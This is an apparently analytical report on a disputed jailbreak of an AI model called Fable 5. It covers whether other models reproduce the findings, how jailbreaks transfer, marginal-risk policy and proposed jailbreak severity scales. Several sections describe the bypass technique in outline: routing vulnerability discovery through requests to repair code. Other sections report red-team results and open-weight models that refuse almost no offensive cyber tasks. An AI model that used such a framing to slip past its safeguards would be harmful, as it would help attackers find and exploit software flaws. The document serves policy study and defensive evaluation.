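Testers who grade answers one at a time will miss such cases, as will classifiers that judge each exchange separately. Monitoring whole accounts is more likely to catch them, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or companies, and an ordinary programmer who repairs a lot of code will leave a similar record.

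The problem has become more pressing since June. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, will allow some vulnerability discovery and that its underlying cyber abilities at least match those of Mythos 5. Defenders will get help that was unavailable from Fable 5, but attackers who only need to locate a flaw may no longer need a jailbreak.

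## Comparing the finding with other models on the market

On the day of the shutdown, according to Axios, Anthropic officials told the administration that the reported jailbreak could be achieved with other models. That can mean two things. Other models may produce the same results when someone asks for them, in which case Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new. Or the same trick may get past other models' safeguards, in which case the whole industry has a problem. People also speak of transfer when they assume that a result for one version of a model holds for the next. Each claim needs its own test:

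- To learn whether another model gives the same output, a tester sets it the same task in any wording it accepts.
- To learn whether an attack transfers, the tester sends the same jailbreak to another model that refuses the plain request.
- To learn whether a result carries over to a new version, the tester repeats the whole test on that version.

Suppose a rival of the school's algebra assistant has no rule against full solutions. It will solve exercise 12 for anyone who asks, so it gives the same output that the pupil got from the school's assistant through roundabout wording. But the jailbreak has not transferred, because the rival has no rule to bypass.

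In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that other public models could find the flaws "without requiring a bypass", which is a claim about the models' output.

### Reproducing Amazon's findings

On 30 June, Anthropic reported that in its own tests, many less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

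Haiku 4.5 is the most informative model on the list. It is small and much less capable than the others, so the demonstration can't have required much skill.

Anthropic lists fewer models that found the flaws than models that demonstrated them, and doesn't explain why. The smaller models may have failed to find the flaws, or Anthropic may have given only a few examples. The evidence therefore shows that even Haiku can demonstrate the flaws, but not that it can find them. This matters because a model that can only demonstrate a flaw is of little use to an attacker who doesn't yet know where the flaw is.

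Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts the models made. A model that finds a flaw every time and one that finds it once in twenty tries both "could" find it, but the first is more useful to an attacker searching thousands of files. Some of the flaws were also in public catalogues, so the models may have memorized them during training. The flaws that Amazon's researchers planted in new code are a better test of a model's ability to search for flaws, but Anthropic did not report separate results for them.

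The open letter from security professionals claims that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi can reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The letter bases this claim on experience. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, it says that many signatories use such models every day for security audits. Moussouris's fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so they could not have repeated its tests. Any independent support they offer is therefore informed opinion about what these models can usually do.

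No outside group appears to have published a reproduction. Amazon's report may contain the closest equivalent, since Luta Security says the researchers gave Mythos and Opus the same requests. Those results would predate the dispute, but neither Amazon nor Moussouris has published how Opus did.

Anthropic's claim is still credible. Anthropic describes the flaws as simple, and both Amazon and the government had the evidence to contradict the claim if it were false. The inferences readers may draw from it about harder tasks are less credible.

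### When a test is too easy

If a test is so easy that every model gets full marks, it can't show which model is better. This is called a ceiling effect. Two invented models illustrate it:

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model B | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A tester who used only the easy tasks would report that the models were equal. Adding a few hard tasks doesn't help much if most of the tasks are still easy. On a set of 90 easy and 10 hard tasks, A would score 91% and B 98%, which most readers would consider a small difference.

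Anthropic's comparison therefore supports the claim that Amazon's outputs added nothing, but not the claim that Fable 5, or the model behind it, is no more dangerous than the other models.

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who criticised the restriction, distinguishes between these claims. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he argues that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He adds that nobody can give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon doesn't claim otherwise.

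The letter goes further and describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This claim has some support in the case of GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI's July 2026 analysis, lists both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. Extending the claim to Sonnet or Kimi K2.7 would require evidence from much harder tasks than Amazon's.

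AISI also found two models that performed about equally well on short tasks but not on a longer one. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated 32-step network attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far overall as the older Opus 4.5. This difference would matter to an attacker, but the short tasks didn't reveal it, even though they included expert problems and the models had not reached a ceiling on them.

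The institute treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

### The same attack on another model

FAR.AI's tests, which ran the same 1,500 attacks on every model, are the best evidence on attack transfer. Timm and colleagues measured how much adding each technique to an attack raised its success rate. They give three examples of techniques that helped consistently across models and fields, and three whose effect varied.

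The difference between well-guarded and poorly guarded models is much larger. Most of the experienced red-teamer's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, but none were universal against Fable 5. A tester can therefore infer almost nothing about whether an attack will work on Fable 5 from its success on Grok 4.5.

Transfer between fields is also limited. Most of the universal jailbreaks that random search found worked in only one of the five fields, while those the red-teamer found more often worked in three or more. A result in chemistry is therefore weak evidence for a claim about cyber unless the tester has tried the same attack there.

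When a tester pastes a public jailbreak into a second model and gets a refusal, the result applies only to that wording, and the idea behind the jailbreak may still work. FAR.AI expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to work poorly, because developers block the versions that circulate widely, so it wrote a new version of each prompt based on the same idea.

Nobody has published a proper test of whether Amazon's technique transfers to other models. Testers would need to find another model that refuses to review code for security problems, then ask it to repair the code. Testing a model that reviews the code without objection wouldn't show whether the technique transfers.

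### The next version

Timm and colleagues also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In biology, ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal against Grok 4.3 and none were universal against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks in total for Grok 4.5. Someone who tested only biology would therefore have reported a large improvement, even though cyber showed none.

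FAR.AI's automated graders missed about a third of the successes in biology, more than in any other field, so some universal biology attacks on Grok 4.5 may have gone unnoticed. The cyber numbers are more reliable because the graders missed only 11% of successes there.

Results for the better-guarded models look more stable across versions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. But UK AISI had found one for GPT-5.5 in April, so FAR.AI's result applies only to its own fixed attacks.

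0DIN, a security vendor that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, counted how many worked on three successive Anthropic models. The number fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is too low because the June shutdown interrupted the test. Testing against a catalogue also tends to make new models look more resistant than they are, since developers can train them against attacks already reported. The decline is good evidence that old jailbreaks stop working, but weaker evidence that new ones have become harder to find.

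Developers can also loosen safeguards on purpose. Fable 5.1 is meant to allow some of the vulnerability discovery that Fable 5 blocked. A test that counts such discovery as a bypass would therefore give different results for the two models, even if their classifiers were equally hard to evade.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. These models matter more to the baseline than closed ones because nobody can withdraw them. Their developers can't monitor private copies or suspend users, and anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training.

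Many open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. UK AISI met almost no resistance when it tested recent ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task but did it after a few more tries. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An attacker who can make do with one of these models doesn't need to jailbreak Fable 5.

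The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. CAISI found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was released about four months before GLM-5.2.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | 4 |
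| AISI | GLM-5.2 | long simulated attacks | just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | several cyber tests | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | combined cyber score | 6–7 |

The testers used different tasks, so the table doesn't show that the gap widened between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. UK AISI's own figures suggest that it narrowed, since UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Models a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. In its full assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag held, an open-weight model would match Mythos 5, released on 9 June, between early December 2026 and early January 2027. But UK AISI cautions that its results don't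 predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A single number for the lag also hides differences between tasks. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3. In those figures, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5%, but trailed both at developing exploits. The comparison with Fable 5 may be misleading. If Fable 5's classifiers were on, they would have passed some tasks to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's score would partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

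UK AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts may make up for some of the difference between the models when success depends partly on luck, but not when the cheaper model lacks a skill the attack requires.

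Comparing models one at a time can also miss what an attacker could do by combining them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker who got Fable 5 to repair someone else's code could therefore leave at least some of the remaining work to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. If Fable 5 supplied only the repair and the other model could not have found the flaw, neither would look dangerous when assessed alone.

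### Marginal risk

The comparison measures uplift, and some developers and regulators also use it to decide what to allow. They judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing technology already makes possible.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known version of this idea. It compares open-weight models with closed ones and with tools such as web search. It asks analysts first to name a specific threat and describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model. They should then present evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. The existing defences, which are easy to forget, include any repairs that the software's maintainers had already published for the catalogued flaws in Amazon's test.

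Anthropic built a similar comparison into Fable 5's safeguards. According to its July account, Anthropic aims to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, rather than block all searching for flaws. Under this rule, the repair requests in Amazon's test were not the main target. But the rule depends on knowing what other models can find, which changes with every release. It also requires a classifier to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

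The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

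The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) lists market analyses of other models' capabilities among the ways a developer can gather information about a risk. It also makes an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The European Commission notes that this part of the code applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

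The exception reduces a developer's duties. Independent experts must normally evaluate a model, but a developer can do without them if the model is already proven comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers of such models need not publish summaries of their safety reports.

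Unlike OpenAI's provision, the code's exception requires that the earlier model has already been shown to comply, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer therefore can't use the exception by pointing to a dangerous rival. The comparison covers benchmark scores and the models' design, which a company rarely knows in detail for a competitor's model, so the exception mostly suits a new version of the company's own model. The Grok results suggest caution even in that case. Grok 4.5 looked safer than its predecessor in biology but no safer in the other fields, and a benchmark of ability would not have detected either result.

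### Whether each release lowers the bar

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases in risk add up. For example, models could be scored from 0 to 100 on how much they help with cyberattacks, and a rule could allow any release within five points of the highest-scoring model available. If the highest score is 20, the rule blocks a model that scores 50. But after releases at 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45, the rule allows the same model, although no one decided that 50 was acceptable.

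In its 12 June statement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already deployed across the industry. This comparison is reassuring only if the existing risks are acceptable.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival prevents some of this. If two developers both followed it, they could not take turns loosening their safeguards, because only the stricter one could cite the other's example. But if a third developer had no such policy, both could still loosen their safeguards to just above its level. A fixed limit, or a comparison with the market on a set date, would avoid the problem, but regulators would then have to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

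The usual reply is that blocking one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. FAR.AI's results support the premise that they can. Timm and colleagues point out that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that helps them. If Anthropic's reproduction is right, the reply is strong for what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, because an attacker could have used Kimi K2.7 instead and no US order would have stopped them.

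But the same fact can support stricter rules for everyone. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that would require developers to protect their models against known attacks with defences that other developers already use. This standard also compares a model with the market, but it uses the better-guarded models as the reference, so it becomes stricter as safeguards improve.

The reply is also much weaker for abilities that only the strongest models have. UK AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. By Epoch AI's estimate, keeping such an ability from the public could give defenders about half a year, provided they can use the strong models in the meantime. The order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, so the organisations in Project Glasswing went two weeks without the model they were supposed to be using to prepare.

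## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic called the Fable 5 jailbreak narrow and Sacks called it serious, but they had no common scale for rating its severity. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 and covers only cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing are also working on it. Anthropic wants developers and governments to have consistent terms for discussing the risk of a jailbreak.

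### How the scale works

A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes. The table combines the July draft with a shorter version from 30 June, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
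| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw (zero points) | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (zero points) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

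Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. If a jailbreak produces twenty suspected flaws and only two are real, it scores lower on capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to identify those two.

The scorer adds up the points and converts the total to a level: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a Critical jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a Low one, so a disagreement of two or three levels is large.

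If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, scorers may use their judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones.

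The minimum makes it harder for a developer to play down a bad result after the score is calculated. But the scorer must first use judgement to choose the points, and developers often contest severity at that stage, according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how a changing baseline affects the rating. Log4Shell was a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

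In December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have provided a large capability gain, so the scorer would have gone on to the other axes. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

The 2021 case also shows why scorers need to be able to raise a level, and it fits Anthropic's first reason for doing so. If the technique finds only Log4Shell, it gets no points for breadth. If a trusted researcher reports the technique privately, it gets none for discoverability. The total then comes from only two axes, even though the flaw put servers around the world at risk.

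Using a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell rates CJS-0 today because attackers can find it without one. A company that never repaired its servers is still as exposed to the flaw as it was in 2021.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The scoring below is an illustration, not an official rating, and it doesn't use Anthropic's severity ranges. Each axis runs from 0 to 4 to keep the arithmetic simple. Totals of 1–4 count as Low, 5–8 as Medium, 9–12 as High and 13–16 as Critical.

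**Capability gain.** Anthropic's tests on other models suggest a score of 0. Sacks's account, in which the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities, suggests a 4. A score of 1 is also defensible, because Fable 5 may have found the flaws more reliably than the other models, which would have saved an attacker some time.

**Breadth.** The technique scores above zero because it worked on several flaws. How far above depends on whether the scorer counts targets or tasks, and Anthropic's definition includes both. The technique has a broad range of targets, since anyone can ask for repairs to any program, but the researchers used it for only one kind of task, repairing code and testing the repair. The illustration uses 1 for a narrow reading and 3 for the government's reading.

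**Ease of weaponization.** Willison (2026) notes that Moussouris confirmed the jailbreak was essentially a request to fix code, which takes no special skill with language models. But Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts, and nobody has publicly shown a complete attack. A score of 3 seems fair whichever of these facts gets more weight.

Two of Anthropic's rules for scoring discoverability conflict in this case. Under one, the technique scores zero because it was still confidential when Amazon's report reached the government on 11 June. Under the other, it gets full marks because programmers ask models to repair code every day, which made the technique effectively public. Press coverage later that month made the full score hard to dispute.

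| | Anthropic's reading | A small gain | The government's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | not scored | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | not scored | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | not scored | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 |
| Total | – | 5 or 9 | 10 or 14 |
| Level | None | Medium or High | High or Critical |

The same finding can therefore receive almost any rating on the scale. The biggest jump comes when capability gain rises from 0 to 1, which moves the rating from None to Medium or High because the other three axes then count. Going from a small gain to the government's reading adds only one more level. This seems backwards, since the difference between a little saved time and the full abilities of Mythos ought to matter more than the difference between no gain and a little saved time. Other cut-offs would change the size of the jump. Anthropic could also limit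 how high a jailbreak with a very small capability gain can score.

Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour would have been a reason to raise the severity level in June. That reason would not have applied for long, because Anthropic had a classifier against the reported technique by the end of the month.

Even if Anthropic is right about capability gain, a CJS-0 rating could mislead people about what happened. In the document that contains the draft, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find is low-risk. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it in Fable 5 even when other models can write the same exploits. If the code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers counts as an exploit, the classifiers failed to stop something they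 were supposed to block, and the jailbreak would still be CJS-0. The two judgements are compatible, because the categories determine what to block and the scale measures how much a particular failure helps attackers, but an official who hears "severity zero" may conclude that no safeguard failed.

### CNAS's alternative

On 26 June, a few days before Anthropic outlined its four axes, CNAS proposed four of its own. *Universality* is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or across several fields. *Depth* is whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

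| What an official might want to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much more can an attacker do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within cyber only | Universality, across all fields |
| Does it hold up over a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

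The most important addition in CNAS's scheme is depth. UK AISI progressed with Fable 5 from single questions to parts of longer tasks. CNAS's axes show this as greater depth, while Anthropic's would show it only indirectly, perhaps as a higher capability gain. CNAS's scheme also covers whether a technique works for both hacking and biological weapons, whereas Anthropic's breadth score counts only the hacking.

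Anthropic's draft is better than CNAS's diffusion axis at separating knowledge of a technique from the effort of using it. Its ease of weaponization rating would distinguish a published prompt that works every time from one that works once in 200 tries. The diffusion axis would not clearly distinguish them, because both would reach the same number of people.

Both schemes rate jailbreaks by marginal risk, which is a weakness because dangerous help that attackers can get elsewhere scores as low as trivial help. CNAS puts "already-available capabilities" at the low end of its unlocks axis, and Anthropic gives them no points for capability gain.

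CNAS would describe a jailbreak on four axes, without points or a total. It would describe the Amazon finding as a technique that worked in one field, at an uncertain depth, and that anyone could reproduce by the end of June, with a dispute over what it unlocked. An official could see from this profile where the disagreement lies, which a bare "CJS-0" or "CJS-4" does not show. But a profile doesn't show which of two jailbreaks to deal with first. CNAS also wants the government to match its response to the severity, so someone would still have to weigh the four axes against each other.

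### Adding up the points

The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without showing how far apart they are. A capability gain of 4 is more than a gain of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Adding the scores treats every point as equal, including points on different axes.

This can be defended if each point multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor. Suppose the risk is the product of capability gain (*G*), breadth (*B*), ease of weaponization (*W*) and discoverability (*D*), each measured as a quantity rather than in points. Then

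log(*G* × *B* × *W* × *D*) = log *G* + log *B* + log *W* + log *D*

and adding points is a rough way of multiplying risks. Anthropic may have something like this in mind, since it describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". It would also justify stopping at zero capability gain, because a product with a zero in it is zero. But it works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis, and Anthropic has published no evidence for that.

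With the simplified points from the illustration, two very different jailbreaks can get the same total:

- A technique reveals one severe flaw that only top experts could otherwise find, and a trusted researcher has kept it secret. It scores 4 for capability gain, 2 for ease and nothing for breadth or discoverability, for a total of 6.
- A technique gives slight help with a range of attacks and is moderately hard to find. It scores 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease and 1 for discoverability, also for a total of 6.

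Both flaws are rated Medium, although most officials would want to hear about the severe one first. A scorer could raise its level, but the rating would then depend on the scorer's judgement, when the total was supposed to determine it.

An older scale from 0DIN shows why the rule about zero capability gain is useful. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique out of 10, with up to 4 points for how many vendors and models it affects, 3 for how flexibly it works across subjects and 3 for how dangerous its output is. A technique that works on every model and every subject but never produces anything dangerous could score 7 here, but it would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

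A technique that works on more models scores higher on 0DIN's scale, but it could score lower on Anthropic's if the scorer reasons that an attacker who can jailbreak other models gains little from jailbreaking the model being scored. Five developers whose models all had the same weakness could then each point to the other four and report no capability gain. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that it said needed no bypass. Anthropic should make this kind of comparison a requirement of its scale, so that only help available without a jailbreak counts towards the baseline.

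### Scoring early and scoring again

Severity ratings inevitably depend somewhat on a changing baseline. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that what counts as an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice. A CJS level should therefore come with a date and a list of the tools and models used for comparison. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a fall from High to None reflects a better safeguard or the release of a competing tool or model.

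Capability gain affects the severity level most, but it also takes the longest to measure. A scorer can judge within minutes whether a technique is easy to use. Finding out whether other models can do what the jailbroken model did requires running them on the same tasks, preferably many times. Anthropic published its comparison with named models 18 days after the government's order. On 12 June, officials who wanted to use the scale would have had to guess the capability gain or rely on Anthropic's word. They could honestly have given only a range, which would have covered most of the scale.

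A rating also applies only to the technique as tested. If a researcher later used repair requests to find flaws that only Mythos-class models can find, the scores for capability gain and breadth would both rise. CNAS therefore wants the government's assessment of a reported attack to include reproducing it, trying variants and testing it on other models. Anthropic calls its calculated level provisional, but that is because scorers may use their judgement to raise it. A rule for when to rescore a technique would help, such as after a fixed number of hours spent trying to extend it.

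### Lessons from software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* divides the ratings into groups. The base group covers characteristics of a flaw that stay the same over time and for all users, such as how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it can do. Other groups cover current threats and the user's own environment.

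Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10, the maximum, as it was in December 2021, while the score in Anthropic's example drops to zero. Both results make sense because CVSS rates the flaw and Anthropic's scale, CJS, rates what a jailbreak adds. But CJS combines factors that CVSS keeps separate. The number of tasks a technique unlocks depends on the version of the model and its safeguards, while what other tools can do and who knows the technique can change within a week. If developers reported these two groups of factors separately, readers could update the second without reassessing the first.

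CVSS is also an example of how people misuse a severity score. Resilient Cyber describes how organisations came to rely mainly on CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although the scores don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. It cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that takes such circumstances into account.

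Security teams can also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Anthropic's scale has no equivalent. A developer that runs its own model is well placed to supply one because it can search its records for signs that people are using a technique, while software vendors usually can't see what happens on their customers' machines. A jailbreak that appears in hundreds of accounts deserves a faster response than one with the same rating that only its discoverer has used.

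Resilient Cyber also criticizes the scale for leaving out where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far worse in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The objection is strong when outsiders hijack a company's AI system. It matters less for the misuse that CJS is meant to rate, because attackers who use a public model to break into other people's systems choose the setup themselves and will give the model whatever tools they can.

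### What has happened since July

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, and Anthropic belongs to the forum. The proposal may therefore have grown out of the July draft, though this is unconfirmed.

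OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers problems such as poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks. It was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the natural organization to run a jailbreak scale and warns against every developer and regulator having its own. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project and so has a stake in that recommendation. The warning is still sound, because an official who saw the same jailbreak rated 7 by 0DIN and zero by Anthropic would be no better informed than in June.

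No government appears to have adopted any of these scales. Anthropic seems to use terms from its own scale. It wrote that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1, and "critical" is the name of the scale's top level. If Anthropic meant the term in that sense, its statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated High.

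## How much proof should be needed to restrict a model

Even if Anthropic and the government had agreed on a severity rating in June, they could still have disagreed about whether to withdraw Fable 5. People who read the evidence the same way will act differently if they disagree about how bad it is to withdraw a safe model compared with leaving a dangerous one online.

Suppose an official and a company executive both see a 10% chance that a bypass allows serious misuse. The official thinks such misuse would do 50 times as much harm as taking the model offline, so the expected harm of leaving it online is five times that of withdrawing it. The executive thinks misuse would do only five times as much harm as a withdrawal, so by her estimate the expected harm of leaving it online is half that of withdrawing it. More testing would lead them to agree only if it moved the chance below 2%, where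 the official would also leave the model online, or above 20%, where the executive would also withdraw it.

### A rule for deciding

The reasoning in this example can be written as a rule with four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the bypass opens serious misuse.
- *H* is the harm that misuse would do.
- *u* is the share of the help that attackers could not get elsewhere.
- *C* is the cost of restricting the model.

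If the model stays online, the expected added harm is *p* × *H* × *u*. A restriction costs *C* whether or not the danger was real. It is therefore worth imposing when

*p* × *H* × *u* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*H* × *u*)

The table gives the lowest *p* that justifies a restriction, for some invented values:

| Harm compared with cost | *u* = 1 | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
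| *H* = 5*C* | 20% | 40% | never |
| *H* = 50*C* | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| *H* = 500*C* | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |

In the middle row, the chance needed to restrict the model is 2% if attackers have no other source of help, and 20% if they can get nine-tenths of that help elsewhere. A 10% chance is therefore enough only in the first case.

All three quantities on the left of the rule have to describe the same misuse, and it is easy to use the wrong *u*. Anthropic's tests suggest that other models could supply practically everything Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers, which would make *u* close to zero and rule out any restriction. But the officials feared that the technique could also unlock abilities that only Mythos had, and for misuse of those abilities *u* would be close to 1. Anthropic's comparison is relevant to that fear only if it lowers *p*, the chance that the technique unlocks more than it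 had so far.

The rule also shows when a finding should change a decision. In the earlier invented example, a narrow jailbreak raised *p*, the chance that a model was badly guarded, from 20% to 21%. A government that restricts a model after such a small change had almost as much reason to restrict it before, so its main reason is probably something else, such as how capable the model is.

### What the rule leaves out

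The rule works with averages, so it treats a 1% chance of a huge loss the same as a guaranteed loss a hundredth of the size. Many people would accept a larger average loss to avoid the huge one if nobody could undo it. Switching off a model is reversible, unlike the theft of a hospital's patient records. An official can allow for this by raising *H*, but how far is a value judgement that test results can't settle. But restrictions can also do lasting damage. Stamos told The Verge, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the US because they now had to plan for political risk.

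Withdrawing the model also takes it away from defenders. If *D* is the harm they would have prevented with it, the condition becomes *p* × *H* × *u* > *C* + *D*. When *D* equals *C*, the thresholds double. In the middle row, they rise from 2% to 4% and from 20% to 40%.

It is harder to say how much proof a temporary measure should need. Taking a model offline for a week sacrifices much less than banning it permanently, but it prevents only the harm that would have begun that week. The main benefit of a pause is time to run tests that could change the decision, so a pause without testing is worth little.

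Officials can also restrict only part of a service. Mowshowitz argues that even a real jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been no reason to take down Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's users were allowed to use the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Leaving Mythos 5 online would have kept *D* much smaller.

### The case for acting early

If officials wait for proof before restricting a model, the proof may come from an attack. A jailbreak that anyone can write in ordinary words could spread to a large share of a popular model's users within hours, while a careful comparison with other models takes days or weeks. When the possible harm is very large, as in the table's bottom row, a chance well below 1% can be enough to justify a restriction.

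The need for secrecy is another reason to act on evidence that looks thin to outsiders. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and an intelligence agency may be unable to explain its judgement. Even Mowshowitz, who thought the June order was a serious mistake, holds that the White House must be able to order a model like Fable offline. He would give it some deference when it says there is an emergency.

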